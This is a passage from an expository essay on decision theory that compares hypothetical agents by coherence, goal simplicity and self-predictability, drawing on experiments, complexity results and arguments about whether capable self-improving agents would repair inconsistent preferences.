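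This strategy needs four states, because the player has to remember which arm came first and whether the other has turned out to be worthless. A player who always starts with the same arm needs only three and scores just as many points. Never trying the other arm can take just one state, as can choosing at random.

Each subject played 20 games. Sixty subjects had to keep track of everything themselves, and the computer kept scrambling the keys so that they couldn't rest a finger on the right one. Another 60 saw what each arm had paid as soon as they had tried it. The payoffs and odds were the same for both groups. Thirty-five percent of the subjects who had to remember used an optimal rule, compared with 72 percent of those who were shown the payoffs. The subjects who had to remember earned about a quarter less than they could have.

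Confusion probably explains some of these losses, since 42 percent of the subjects who had to remember seemed to choose arbitrarily. But so did 27 percent of those who had made at most one mistake in a quiz on the rules. The most convincing evidence comes from the subjects who understood the game well and played it optimally. Among them, 75 percent of those who had to remember used the three-state version, with its habitual first arm, while 79 percent of those who had the computer's help used the four-state version. Such a habit earns no extra points and is unlikely to arise by accident, so it looks like a deliberate way to save effort. When the researchers instead distracted people with a second task, decisions took twice as long, but the rules people used didn't change systematically.

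The subjects were simplifying their policies, not their goals. Presumably they all wanted more money, which is already about as short as a description of a goal can be. An agent under pressure to save memory may therefore end up with a simple policy that serves its simple goal badly.

### Checklists

An agent can also maximize utility in very few steps if it can go through the shortlist more than once. Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti (2008), in *A Million Answers to Twenty Questions*, study people who choose by checklist, which is an ordered list of properties. The agent takes one property at a time and strikes out every option that lacks it, skipping any property that would eliminate all the remaining options.

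Psychologists had presented checklists as an alternative to maximizing utility that takes less effort. Mandler and his co-authors proved that anyone who uses a checklist is maximizing a preference relation. Each option has a sequence of "yes" or "no" answers, one for each property in the order of the checklist. If we rank the options by these sequences, like words in a dictionary with "yes" before "no", the checklist always picks the option that comes first. Its user is therefore maximizing this ranking, and can't have circular preferences.

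A checklist can also be short. For an agent with n levels of preference, it needs only k properties, where k is the smallest whole number for which 2ᵏ is at least n. Twenty properties are enough for a million levels, and five are enough for a strict ranking of 27 flats.

An agent that adds up the scores has seven levels, from a total of 3 to a total of 9, so it needs three properties:

1. The total is at least 6.
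2. The total is 4, 5, 8 or 9.
3. The total is odd.

If three flats have totals of 6, 7 and 8, all of them pass the first test and only the 8 passes the second. If two flats have totals of 4 and 5, neither passes the first test, both pass the second, and the 5 wins on the third. The method is to number the levels from 1 to 7 in binary and base each property on one digit.

A flat-hunter would be unlikely to think of these properties, and Mandler and colleagues concede that the shortest checklist may not be the easiest to use. A more serious problem with measuring simplicity by the number of properties is that a property can be any set of flats, and stating an arbitrary set takes 27 bits, one for each flat. The shuffled ranking also has a five-property checklist, but listing the flats that have each property takes 135 bits, more than the 93 needed to state the ranking itself.

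| What we count | Shuffled ranking | Size, then quiet, then light |
|---|---|---|
| Bits to pick out the ranking | about 93 | about 5.6 |
| States needed to read a list once | 26 | 26 |
| Properties on the shortest checklist | 5 | 5 |

The two goals differ only in how many bits it takes to describe them. An agent could use very little memory or ask very few questions and still have a goal that nobody could summarize.

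How long a description a goal needs also depends on which questions the agent can ask. Safonov (2023), in *Slow and Easy*, models a shopper whose attention jumps at random from one item to another. The shopper can ask yes-or-no questions about the item in view, but only those its language allows. Safonov measures complexity by counting transitions, the possible moves from one memory state to another or to a final choice. The shopper must end up with the best item almost every time, but can take any amount of time to do so.

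If the shopper ranks 27 flats without ties, it needs at least 15 transitions. It can manage with 15 only if its language includes five questions whose answers, each worth a fixed number of points, add up to a score that ranks the flats correctly. With an unhelpful language, it may need more than 52 transitions, but never more than 78 if its questions can tell the flats apart. The choice of language therefore affects how hard a goal is to act on, as well as how hard it is to state.

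### Short preferences that conflict

The feature-counting rule is short but leads to circular preferences. Circles can be much harder to find in other short sets of preferences. Computer scientists often represent preferences with a *CP-net*, a collection of rules such as "in a quiet flat, I prefer bright to dark, other things being equal". CP-nets exist because complete rankings can become too long to write out. Thirty yes-or-no features give more than a billion possible flats, but a few dozen rules may be enough to describe someone's preferences among them.

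Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, give an example with two features and four rules that translates easily into flats:

- In a quiet flat, the agent prefers bright to dark.
- In a noisy flat, it prefers dark to bright.
- In a bright flat, it prefers noisy to quiet.
- In a dark flat, it prefers quiet to noisy.

An agent might prefer a noisy, bright flat to a quiet, bright one, a noisy, dark flat to a noisy, bright one, a quiet, dark flat to a noisy, dark one, and a quiet, bright flat to a quiet, dark one. These preferences take few words to describe, and no two of them directly contradict each other, but together they form a cycle. A dealer could therefore run a money pump on the agent, charging it for each swap until it ran out of money.

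With two features, a circle is easy to find by hand. With many features, a circle may run through a great many flats before it closes. Goldsmith and her co-authors proved that deciding whether a CP-net is free of circles is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time, and PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class. Computer scientists generally expect that no fast method solves every case of such a problem. Determining whether the agent prefers one given flat to another, by following chains of its rules, is equally hard.

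The proof turns planning problems into preferences. In a planning problem, actions change the world step by step, and the question is whether some sequence of them leads from the start to the goal. A preference rule can serve as an action, since it lets the agent improve a flat by changing one feature. Asking whether a chain of improvements leads from one flat to another is then like asking whether a plan exists.

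This result is about the worst case, and many CP-nets are easy to check. But an agent could have preferences short enough to read in a minute and still be unable to work out, in any practical amount of time, whether they are coherent. If it found a circle, it could remove it, but a long search that found none wouldn't show that the preferences were coherent.

One way to avoid the problem is to put the features in order and let the preference about each one depend only on earlier ones. A CP-net of this kind never contains a circle of preferences, but it can't express some sensible tastes. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish, and who also prefers meat with red wine and fish with white. The choices of food and wine depend on each other, so neither can come first. The diner's preferences are still coherent, because no series of swaps,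 each to a dinner they prefer, leads back to the dinner they started with.

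## What it takes to forecast one's own behaviour

An agent can know all its preferences and still be unable to predict its choices, since working out what those preferences imply may take a lot of computation. We can measure how well an agent predicts its choices by repeating the Sunday test, in which the flat-hunter looks at Monday's shortlist and predicts which flat it will take.

*Accuracy* is the share of an agent's forecasts that come true. *Calibration* is the match between its confidence and its record. If it gives its forecast an 80 percent chance on a hundred Sundays, it should be right on about 80 of the Mondays. An agent can be well calibrated without being accurate. Suppose it has a strict ranking and must make its forecast before it sees the shortlist, a random five of the 27 flats. Its best guess is its favourite flat, which will be on the list 5 times in 27, or about 19 percent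 of the time. If it gives that guess a 19 percent chance, it is well calibrated, but it will be wrong about four weeks out of five. If it makes its forecast after seeing the list, it can be right every week.

We can compare the computing a forecast takes with the computing that goes into the decision itself. A forecast's *horizon* is how far ahead the agent is looking. An agent that always knows on Sunday what it will do on Monday may have no idea what it will do next spring, when the market will be different and the agent may care more about light.

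An agent's self-predictability depends on how its behaviour relates to its self-model and its computing power, so its goal alone doesn't determine it. Two agents might both rank flats by size, then quiet, then light, and always choose accordingly. The first has this rule in its self-model, but the second believes it puts light first, so its forecast fails whenever the two rules pick different flats. They have the same goal and the same policy, but only the first can reliably predict its choices. Even an agent with the right self-model can't forecast Monday's choice if it needs until Tuesday to apply that model to a long shortlist.

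### Choices that take work to find

A chess player that wants only to win has a simple goal, but in the middle of a game it usually can't predict its next move until it has analysed the position. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, looking two moves ahead for both sides means considering about 810,000 (30⁴) lines of play, and looking three moves ahead means about 729 million. Good players skip most of these lines, but they still have to search, and a completely clear goal doesn't shorten the search.

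The player can forecast some things with little computation. It knows its move if only one is legal, or if it has memorized the opening. It can also expect to beat a beginner without knowing which moves it will play. For other positions, it could learn from its old games to guess its own moves quickly. Those guesses would often be right, but they would tend to fail where a long search changes which move it chooses. If it accepts some errors, it can forecast its moves with much less computation than it needs to choose them.

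### Lloyd's theorem

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, asks whether any method could always forecast an agent's decision faster than the agent makes it. He treats a decision-maker, or "decider", as a program that reads a description of a problem and answers yes or no. If deciders have unlimited time, no program can forecast all of them, because no program can determine in every case whether a decider will ever reach an answer. This follows from Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

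Real agents have deadlines, so Lloyd also considers deciders limited to T steps, and counts a failure to answer by then as a no. *Free agency and determinism* (2021), restating his argument, notes that a program can then predict every decision, for instance by running the decider until the deadline. The remaining question is whether a program can predict the decision faster than by running the decider.

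No program can forecast every decider's answer to every problem within that decider's own time limit. Suppose a program f could. We could then build a decider g that takes the description of a program, uses f to forecast how that program would answer if it received its own description, and gives the opposite answer. Since g does almost nothing except run f, it finishes in time too. But when g receives its own description, it gives the opposite of whatever f forecasts, so the forecast is wrong.

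Lloyd concludes that any general method of forecasting must sometimes take longer than the decider does. Strictly, g takes a few extra steps to copy its input, so the argument does not rule out a method that is faster by about that much. Lloyd cites a way of computing g's answers in on the order of T² steps, or around a million steps for a decision that took a thousand.

Lloyd then goes further and says that anyone who wants to know a decision in advance must put in at least as much effort as the decider. The theorem doesn't support this. It applies to methods that have to work for every decider, and it implies only that they will be slow for some. A flat-hunter that counts to a billion and then takes the first flat on the list is very easy to forecast, even though its decision takes a long time. Lloyd says he used to study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe, feeling that anything was possible,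 and then always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew what he would order, and he could have known too by remembering his previous lunches.

A particular agent may have a shortcut for predicting its own choices, but no shortcut works for all agents. Lloyd also remarks that our behaviour becomes provably unpredictable precisely when we reason logically, but his proof applies to foolish programs as much as to sensible ones. He points out that anything more capable than a thermostat can predict it entirely, but the thermostat can't forecast its own behaviour because it is too simple to model itself.

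### Agents that defy a forecast

The decider g is like an agent that is choosing between two flats, one quiet and one bright, and does the opposite of any forecast it reads. If a friend tells it that it will take the quiet flat, it takes the bright one. A faster computer wouldn't help the friend, but the friend can be right every time by writing the forecast down and keeping it sealed until the agent has chosen. The agent can't hide its own forecasts from itself, so it always predicts its own choice wrongly, even though others can predict it perfectly.

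*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) claims that a free agent's action will not always be predictable, even to someone with full information about the agent and even if the agent never decides at random. The contrary flat-hunter supports this claim only if the forecaster has to announce the forecast. Few people are always this contrary, but someone who hears that they always order the same dish may well order another. Announcing a forecast can also make it more likely to come true, since telling a friend which flat you will take gives you a reason to take it.

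Other agents make themselves hard to predict by choosing at random, sometimes for good reason. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. If the player who wants them to differ shows heads 70 percent of the time, an opponent who notices can show heads every time and win 70 percent of the games. If that player tosses a fair coin instead, they will lose only half the games on average, however shrewd the opponent is.

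This player's goal is simple and its preferences may be perfectly coherent. But before the toss, it can't expect to forecast its move correctly more than half the time, however well it knows itself. Its best forecast is "50 percent", which is perfectly calibrated. If it tossed the coin a minute early and kept the result to itself, it could predict its move with certainty during that minute.

### Predicting a choice while making it

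Some philosophers think that even agents that aren't contrary and don't toss coins face a further obstacle, because someone who is deliberating can't rationally assign probabilities to their options. The slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Wolfgang Spohn wrote in 1977 that almost everyone would think it absurd for a person to assign probabilities to things that they control and can bring about at will. Hájek quotes this in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* and replies that he doesn't find it absurd.

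Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, gives an argument based on betting. Suppose our agent prefers the quiet flat to the bright one, and someone offers it a ticket that pays £100 if it takes the quiet flat. The agent can buy the ticket and then take that flat, so the ticket is worth up to £100 to it. If the price an agent will pay measures how probable it thinks the outcome is, this agent must be certain it will take the quiet flat. Taking the bright flat is then no longer a serious possibility, so the agent has only one option left and the principle "choose the better flat" has nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this result by holding that an agent shouldn't assign probabilities to its options while it is choosing between them.

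The slogan overstates his position. He thinks such probabilities are useless for deliberation, but not contradictory, and he accepts that people can predict their own choices when they aren't deliberating about them. His argument therefore doesn't apply to an agent that forecasts on Sunday what it will choose on Monday, if it leaves the choosing until Monday. Nor does it apply to an agent that works backwards through a dealer's offers, since that agent is predicting its later choices and not the one it is making.

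Rabinowicz criticizes the argument in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002). He objects that if the agent has any doubt that it will take the quiet flat, it should be wary of paying £100 for a ticket that can at best return the £100. Levi replies that buying the ticket and taking the flat is a single option under the agent's control, which leaves no room for doubt. Rabinowicz also asks about two flats that the agent likes equally. Levi's reasoning seems to imply that the agent should be certain that it will take each of them, which is absurd. Levi agrees that this would be absurd, but he says that in a tie, the agent's preferences don't determine what it should pay for a ticket on either flat.

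Levi's defence has a drawback. If the agent controls whether the ticket pays out, the price it will pay depends on what it can bring about, so we have little reason to treat that price as a measure of what it expects. The agent could be 70 percent confident that it will take the quiet flat and still pay £100 for the ticket, because buying the ticket would settle which flat it takes.

Hájek also objects that people who are deliberating are uncertain about what they will do, and that probability is our best theory of uncertainty. Someone choosing wine at dinner can judge that they are more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and that either is more likely than drinking a shot of petrol. He adds that if you had read all about an unnamed person's decision and formed a view of what they would probably do, it would be odd to stop having those probabilities on discovering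 that the person is you.

He also points out that the gaps would spread to other beliefs. If he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, then he can't assign a probability to her worrying either. This makes it hard to accept that such probabilities are useless. A flat-hunter may have to book a removal van before it has finished deciding on a flat. Knowing how likely it is to take the flat across town would help it decide about the van, though not about which flat to choose.

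Liu and Price's *Heart of DARCness* defends a core of the thesis but traces some of the apparent disagreement to terminology. Vavova, a philosopher who commented on Hájek's paper, describes the thesis as saying that it isn't rational to take predictions of your choice into account while you deliberate. This version is more plausible than a ban on having the predictions at all, because "I'll probably take the bright flat" is seldom a reason to take it. An agent can make the forecast and leave it out when weighing up the flats.

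### The same preferences with different forecasts

An agent's forecasts can affect what it does without changing its preferences. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, imagine someone who must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. The films get better each week, so the enjoyment lost by missing one rises from 3 to 5, 8 and then 13. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever the person writes it.

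A consistent person weighs every week equally and writes the report in week 1, when it costs only 3. The other two people are impatient and give full weight to today's cost but only half weight to any future cost.

One of them wrongly expects to be patient from next week on. In week 1, they compare a cost of 3 today with half of 5, or 2.5, and put the report off until week 2. In week 2, they compare 5 with half of 8, or 4, and put it off again. In week 3, they compare 8 with half of 13, or 6.5, and put it off once more. They write the report in week 4 and miss the best film.

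The other person foresees this impatience and reasons backwards. In week 3, they would put the report off until week 4. Waiting in week 2 would therefore mean a cost of 13, which counts as 6.5, so they would rather write the report then, at a cost of 5. In week 1, that future cost of 5 counts as only 2.5, which is less than the 3 for writing the report immediately, so they put it off and write it in week 2.

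O'Donoghue and Rabin stress that the two impatient people have identical preferences and differ only in what they believe about their future preferences. One forecasts correctly throughout. The other expects in week 1 to act in week 2, and in week 2 to act in week 3, and is wrong both times.

Foreseeing the impatience doesn't make it go away. Suppose the report is due to be written in week 2. A month beforehand, either impatient person would pay a little to move it to week 1, because both weeks are still in the future. When week 1 arrives, they would prefer week 2 and pay a little to move it back. The person who expects to be patient would make both trades and lose money. The one who forecasts correctly would foresee the second trade and refuse the first, unless they could make the new date binding. This person's preferences still change from one date to the next, though they may form a perfectly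 good ranking at any given moment.

According to O'Donoghue and Rabin, only people who foresee their impatience would want to restrict their own future choices, and the existence of Christmas savings clubs and alcohol clinics is evidence that some people do foresee it. But better forecasts don't always help. Suppose the same three people each have a free ticket to one of the four films, again valued at 3, 5, 8 and 13. The consistent person waits for the best film. The person who expects to be patient uses the ticket in week 3, because 8 beats half of 13. The person who foresees their impatience knows they would do the same if they still had the ticket in week 3. They would therefore use it in week 2, because 5 beats half of 8, and so they use it in week 1, because 3 beats half of 5.

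| Person | Writes the report | Value of film missed | Uses the free ticket | Value of film seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Week 1 | 3 | Week 4 | 13 |
| Impatient and foresees it | Week 2 | 5 | Week 1 | 3 |
| Impatient but expects to be patient | Week 4 | 13 | Week 3 | 8 |

### How much of their impatience people foresee

Real people seem to fall somewhere between these two kinds of impatience. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, asked 100 participants over seven weeks how many dull transcription tasks they would do at various wages. They chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks when the work was immediate than when it was for a later date. This corresponds to giving the future a weight of 0.83, instead of the one half in the example.

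The researchers also asked participants to predict their own choices, and estimated that people understood no more than 24 percent of their bias, so those whose real weight was 0.83 expected it to be about 0.96 or higher. Participants also wanted 4 to 12 percent fewer tasks when they answered just after working instead of just before. Being tired today can apparently distort people's view of what they will want on another day.

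*Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) found more self-knowledge than the earlier experiment did. Online participants chose 14 percent fewer tasks for the same day than for a later one, and had predicted a difference of 10 percent. The estimated weight on future effort was between 0.70 and 0.79, while the weight participants expected was between 0.80 and 0.88, so they foresaw roughly three-fifths of their bias. The gap between the two weights was not statistically significant. Some of the difference from the earlier experiment may be due to timing, since these sessions were a day apart instead of a week.

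About 87 percent of the predictions came within two jobs of the participant's later choice, on a scale that ran from 3 to 13 jobs. So people can be fairly accurate about themselves and still tend to err in the same direction. Cerrone and colleagues mention an experiment by Fedyk (2024) in which people predicted other people's impatience better than their own.

### Learning an agent's choices from examples

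Lloyd's wife didn't need to know how he made up his mind, because she had seen what he ordered. How many choices a forecaster has to see depends on what rule, if any, the agent follows. If the flat-hunter followed no rule, seeing its choices from a million shortlists wouldn't help us predict its choices from the other 133 million. If it follows a strict ranking, we can use each choice to predict others. For example, if it takes A over B and B over C, it will take A over C.

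Kalai (2003), in *Learnability and rationality of choice*, proved that coherent agents are comparatively easy to predict. He used a standard from statistics called *probably approximately correct* learning, in which an observer who sees a random sample of choices must, with high probability, be able to predict most other choices of the same kind. For agents that choose by a ranking of N options, the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to N, even though the number of possible shortlists doubles with every new option. Kalai also showed that, among classes of choice rules that don't treat particular options as special, none is easier to learn in this sense.

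This link between coherence and predictability doesn't depend on simplicity. An observer who knows only that the agent has some ranking can learn the shuffled one as easily as the one that goes by size, then quiet, then light. A teacher who knows either ranking can convey it exactly with 26 examples, showing that the agent prefers the best flat to the second best, the second best to the third, and so on. An observer who has to discover the ranking by asking about pairs may need at least 94 questions, because each answer provides at most one bit and the ranking contains slightly more than 93. Simplicity helps if the observer knows about it in advance. If they know that the agent compares flats feature by feature, six well-chosen questions are enough to find out which of the 48 possible rankings it uses.

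Agents with circular preferences can be predictable too. Salant (2007), in *On the learnability of majority rule*, studied a chooser that ranks the options by three criteria and takes whichever of two options ranks higher on at least two of them. This is close to the feature-counting rule and can also produce circles. An observer who doesn't know the criteria may have to see all 351 choices between pairs of flats to be sure of every one, because even if 350 of them fit a perfect ranking, the last could go against it. But the number of examples the observer needs to predict most of the choices again grows only in proportion to N.

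However, Kalai (2001), in *Learnability and Rationality of Choice*, an earlier version of his paper, conjectured that choices which genuinely combine the preferences of a large society are never learnable in this way. Even for a single coherent agent, a number of examples proportional to N is impractically large when thirty yes-or-no features produce a billion possible flats.

An agent can use the same method on itself by keeping a diary of its choices. It doesn't need special insight into its own workings, but its preferences have to stay the same, unlike those of O'Donoghue and Rabin's impatient people. It also has to know which option leads to which outcome. Two examples are enough to establish that a chess player prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss, but nobody, including the player, can predict the player's next move from those preferences alone.

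## Agents that have some of the properties and lack the others

An agent can have or lack each of the three properties, which gives eight combinations, and we can build an agent for each. The chess player, for example, has a coherent, simple goal but isn't self-predictable.

We give all eight agents the same three tests. We test coherence by looking for a way to run a money pump on the agent. We call its goal simple if it takes fewer than 47 bits, half of what a typical ranking of the 27 flats takes. We test self-predictability by running the Sunday test for a hundred weeks, with two options on each list and one minute for each forecast, and the agent passes if it is right at least 90 times. The two numerical cut-offs are arbitrary, but no agent comes close to either.

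Three of the agents choose between two puzzles without being shown the flats, and each gets the flat named by the solution to the puzzle it chooses. Each puzzle has thirty yes-or-no questions, and only one of the 2³⁰ (about a billion) possible sets of answers fits the clues. An agent can check a million sets a second, so solving both puzzles takes it up to 36 minutes. It has two hours on Monday but only one minute on Sunday, when it can check less than 3 percent of the possible sets for the two puzzles.

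### Four agents with simple goals

The agent with all three properties compares flats by size, then quiet, then light. This rule ranks the flats, so the agent's preferences don't go in circles, and specifying the ranking takes about 5.6 bits. On Sunday the agent only has to apply the rule to two flats at a time, so it gets all hundred forecasts right.

If this agent is given puzzles instead of flats, it wants what it wanted before, so its goal is just as coherent and just as short. But a minute is rarely enough to solve even one puzzle, so its forecasts come true only about half the time. It can still predict that it will end up with the better of the two flats, because it will have solved both puzzles before it chooses. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* describes a similar case. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, couldn't foresee its exact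 moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games and had good reason to believe that it was trying to win.

An agent that takes whichever of two flats wins on more features, or the first one listed if neither does, is simple and self-predictable but not coherent. Its rule takes 3 bits to specify, one per feature for whether it wants more or less of that feature, and it can predict its choice in seconds by applying the rule. But if it wants more of every feature, it picks 1-3-2 over 3-2-1, 2-1-3 over 1-3-2, and 3-2-1 over 2-1-3, so its preferences form a cycle.

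Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, found people who resembled this agent. He offered Harvard undergraduates pairs of gambles from a series of five, which ran from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. He had selected eight of 18 students because they seemed to choose the bigger prize when the odds were close and the better odds when they were far apart. Someone who follows that rule has circular preferences, since they prefer each gamble to the next one in the series but prefer the last to the first. Six of the eight made circular choices in the main experiment, and the result was statistically significant for five of them.

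One student described this rule in an interview afterwards, and Tversky found that it matched the student's choices well. When asked whether choosing this way could lead to circular preferences, the student replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." He knew his rule well enough to forecast most of his choices, but he hadn't worked out what it implied.

Regenwetter and colleagues (2011), in *Transitivity of preferences*, reconsidered Tversky's data along with more than 20 other studies and found many of the results consistent with preferences that contain no circles. Tversky had counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if he chose it more than half the time. But suppose someone picks one of three rankings (A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B) at random each time they choose. They will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two times out of three each, although none of the rankings contains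 a circle. So, at least for this student, his own account of his rule is better evidence than the percentages.

The impatient person who wrongly expects to be patient has a simple goal but lacks coherence and self-predictability. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's example, this person has to miss one of four films to write a report. If the films' values are whole numbers from 0 to 15, stating them takes 16 bits, and stating the weight the person puts on the future to the nearest tenth takes about 3 more. The person is open to a money pump, and only the last of their three forecasts about when they will write the report comes true. Unlike the puzzle solver, they wouldn't do better with more time to think, because their self-model is wrong.

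### Four agents with long goals

An agent can be coherent and self-predictable without having a simple goal. Suppose its ranking comes from 27 shuffled cards, and it keeps the ranking in a table that it can read. The ranking has no circles, so the agent is coherent. It is also self-predictable, because on Sunday it can look up the two flats and see which it will take. But its goal isn't simple, since describing the ranking takes about 93 bits.

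We could instead toss a coin for each of the 351 pairs of flats and give the agent a table of the results. It can look up its choices just as quickly, so it still predicts them perfectly, but its goal is neither simple nor coherent. The goal takes 351 bits to describe, and it contains so many circles that nobody could say what the agent is trying to achieve. Any three flats form a circle with probability 1/4, so we would expect about 731 circles among the 2,925 possible trios.

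If these two agents choose between puzzles, they also lose self-predictability. The agent with the shuffled ranking then has only coherence, and the agent with the coin-toss table has none of the three properties.

| Agent | Coherent? | Simple? | Self-predictable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks flats by size, then quiet, then light | Yes | Yes (5.6 bits) | Yes (100 of 100 forecasts right) |
| Has the same ranking but chooses between puzzles | Yes | Yes (5.6 bits) | No (about 50 of 100) |
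| Has a shuffled ranking | Yes | No (93 bits) | Yes (100 of 100) |
| Takes the flat that wins on more features | No | Yes (3 bits) | Yes (100 of 100) |
| Has a shuffled ranking and chooses between puzzles | Yes | No (93 bits) | No (about 50 of 100) |
| Wrongly expects to be patient | No | Yes (19 bits) | No (1 of 3) |
| Has a coin-toss table | No | No (351 bits) | Yes (100 of 100) |
| Has a coin-toss table and chooses between puzzles | No | No (351 bits) | No (about 50 of 100) |

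### Would a capable agent repair itself?

Seven of these agents have a flaw, or at least an inconvenience, that a capable agent might notice and fix. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicts that self-improving systems will want to clarify their goals and understand themselves. He imagines a chess program whose makers also want it to play checkers. Before each action, the program has to decide how much each game matters, and it could settle the question by writing down its preferences as a utility function.

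The LessWrong post *AI prediction case study 5* replies that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't directly imply that an AI will be driven to maximize expected utility. But suppose Omohundro is right and our agents repair every fault they can.

The agent that counts features is easy to repair. If it adds up the scores instead, the three flats in its circle all total 6, and the circle disappears. The new rule also takes 3 bits, so the repair doesn't make the goal any longer. The repair changes 48 of the agent's 351 answers. In 12 of these, the agent had a preference and becomes indifferent, and in the other 36 it was indifferent and gains a preference, so it never reverses a preference.

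Tversky proved that an agent like this has few other ways to avoid circular preferences. Suppose it compares two flats one feature at a time, converts each difference into an advantage for one of them, and picks the flat with the greater total advantage. With three or more features, its preferences are transitive only if each advantage is proportional to the difference, so that a difference of d in a feature counts for t × d. The agent can use a different t for each feature, but it can't treat small differences as negligible. Tversky assumed that the advantage grows continuously with the difference, so his model includes counting wins only as a limiting case, in which any difference gives the full advantage.

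An agent can't add up scores if it can say only which flat is better on each feature, not by how much. In *Economics and Language* (2000), Rubinstein considers a car buyer who wants whichever car is better on most of three criteria: price, safety and a consumer report's ranking. He proves that if a rule in such a limited language always produces complete and transitive preferences, it must take the criteria one by one in a fixed order. Our agent could therefore switch to comparing flats by size, then quiet, then light. That rule is still short, but adopting it changes 108 of the agent's answers and reverses 27 of them. How many answers the agent must change to become coherent depends on what its language can express.

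### When the repair costs too much

Adding up scores exactly isn't always the best method for an agent that makes random errors. In *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) showed people two streams of bars side by side and asked which was higher on average. The participants tended to discount whichever bar was lower at each moment. Suppose our agent likewise counted only half of each losing score. Comparing 3-2-1 with 1-3-2, it would give the first flat 3 + 1 + ½ = 4½ and the second ½ + 3 + 2 = 5½, so it would prefer the second. Its preferences would form the same cycle as those of the agent that counts features.

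In their simulations, this method was more accurate than exact adding when the running totals contained enough random error. It usually widens the gap between the better stream and the worse one, so an error is less likely to put the wrong stream ahead. Participants whose totals seemed noisier also discounted the lower bars more heavily. In one experiment, 11 of the 21 participants made significantly circular choices, though only three did so by a stricter test. Tsetsos and colleagues acknowledge that amplifying both streams equally might work even better, but they assume that brains lack the resources to do so. A machine that does exact arithmetic wouldn't have this reason to keep a method that produces circular choices.

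An agent that is short of time may also do better by breaking the axioms. Suppose it wants to maximize the expected square root of its total winnings and has to make 98 decisions, all of which depend on a single draw from balls numbered 1 to 100. In decision n, it chooses between a ticket that pays £1 if ball n is drawn and a ticket that pays £1 if either ball 99 or ball 100 is drawn.

If the agent considers each decision separately, it will always bet on balls 99 and 100, because that ticket is twice as likely to win. It then has a 2 percent chance of winning £98, and its expected utility is 0.02 × √98, or about 0.2. If it bets on balls 99 and 100 only once and takes the other ticket 97 times, it has a 99 percent chance of winning £1, and its expected utility is 0.99.

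The better plan is easy to find in this case, but no known method quickly finds the best plan for every set of decisions of this kind. Camara (2021) proved in *Computationally Tractable Choice* that if an agent with this goal, or any of many similar ones, always decides quickly and obeys the expected-utility axioms, the share of the best possible result that it can guarantee falls towards zero as the number of decisions grows. The proof relies on a standard conjecture that certain problems have no fast solution.

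The agent can guarantee at least half of the best result by making its decisions in order, taking into account the tickets it already holds but ignoring later decisions. With the hundred balls, this method finds the best plan. But an agent that uses it violates the continuity axiom, so no von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function fits its choices. Such an agent need not have circular preferences or be open to exploitation by a dealer.

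Camara's theorem concerns worst cases, which may be rare. In *Tractable Choice* (2023), Camara imagines an agent that finds the best option 99 percent of the time and settles for a worse one when the search would take too long. He says this may be perfectly reasonable but isn't maximizing expected utility, because the standard definition requires the best choice every time. An agent with a deadline may therefore leave some of its inconsistencies alone even if it knows about them.

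### What repair leaves behind

Repair makes less difference to the agents with long goals. The agent with the coin-toss table can remove its circular preferences by adopting a ranking, which shortens its goal from 351 bits to about 93. It would presumably choose the ranking that preserves as many of its preferences as possible. Fair coin tosses set those preferences, so every ranking is equally likely to be the one it chooses, and hardly any rankings have short descriptions. It could instead rank flats by size, then quiet, then light, but it would have to reverse about 175 of its preferences, and coherence alone gives it no reason to do that. The agent with the shuffled ranking is already coherent, so it has nothing to repair.

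The impatient person can correct their self-model by noticing that they keep putting the report off. They are then self-predictable but still incoherent, because they still give the future half weight. According to O'Donoghue and Rabin, when a reward is immediate, slight impatience can severely harm only people who foresee it. To become coherent as well, this person would have to give every week equal weight. They would be glad for their future selves to do that, but each week they would rather make an exception for the current one.

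With a computer 36 times as fast, the puzzle solvers could solve both puzzles within Sunday's minute and forecast their answers perfectly. But if each puzzle had six more questions, solving both would take up to 64 minutes even on that computer, and they would be back to guessing. Extra power therefore improves self-prediction only if the problems don't grow too. They often do, because an agent with more power can take on problems it couldn't solve before. A chess program on a faster machine, for example, usually uses the extra speed to look further ahead.

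Self-prediction is harder for an agent that improves itself between Sunday and Monday. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), an agent that could predict its smarter successors' actions in detail would already be as smart as they are. The agent therefore has to reason about its successors' actions in abstract terms, as Deep Blue's programmers did about its moves. This applies to choices that require the successor's extra ability. But the old version can easily predict that any upgraded version that still puts size first will take the larger of two flats in plain view.

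If the eight agents had exact arithmetic, no deadlines and enough computing power to solve every puzzle in a minute, they could fix all their circular preferences and bad forecasts. The four that began with simple goals would then have all three properties. The other four would be coherent and self-predictable, but their goals would still take about 93 bits to state.

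## The argument that capable agents converge on compact utility functions

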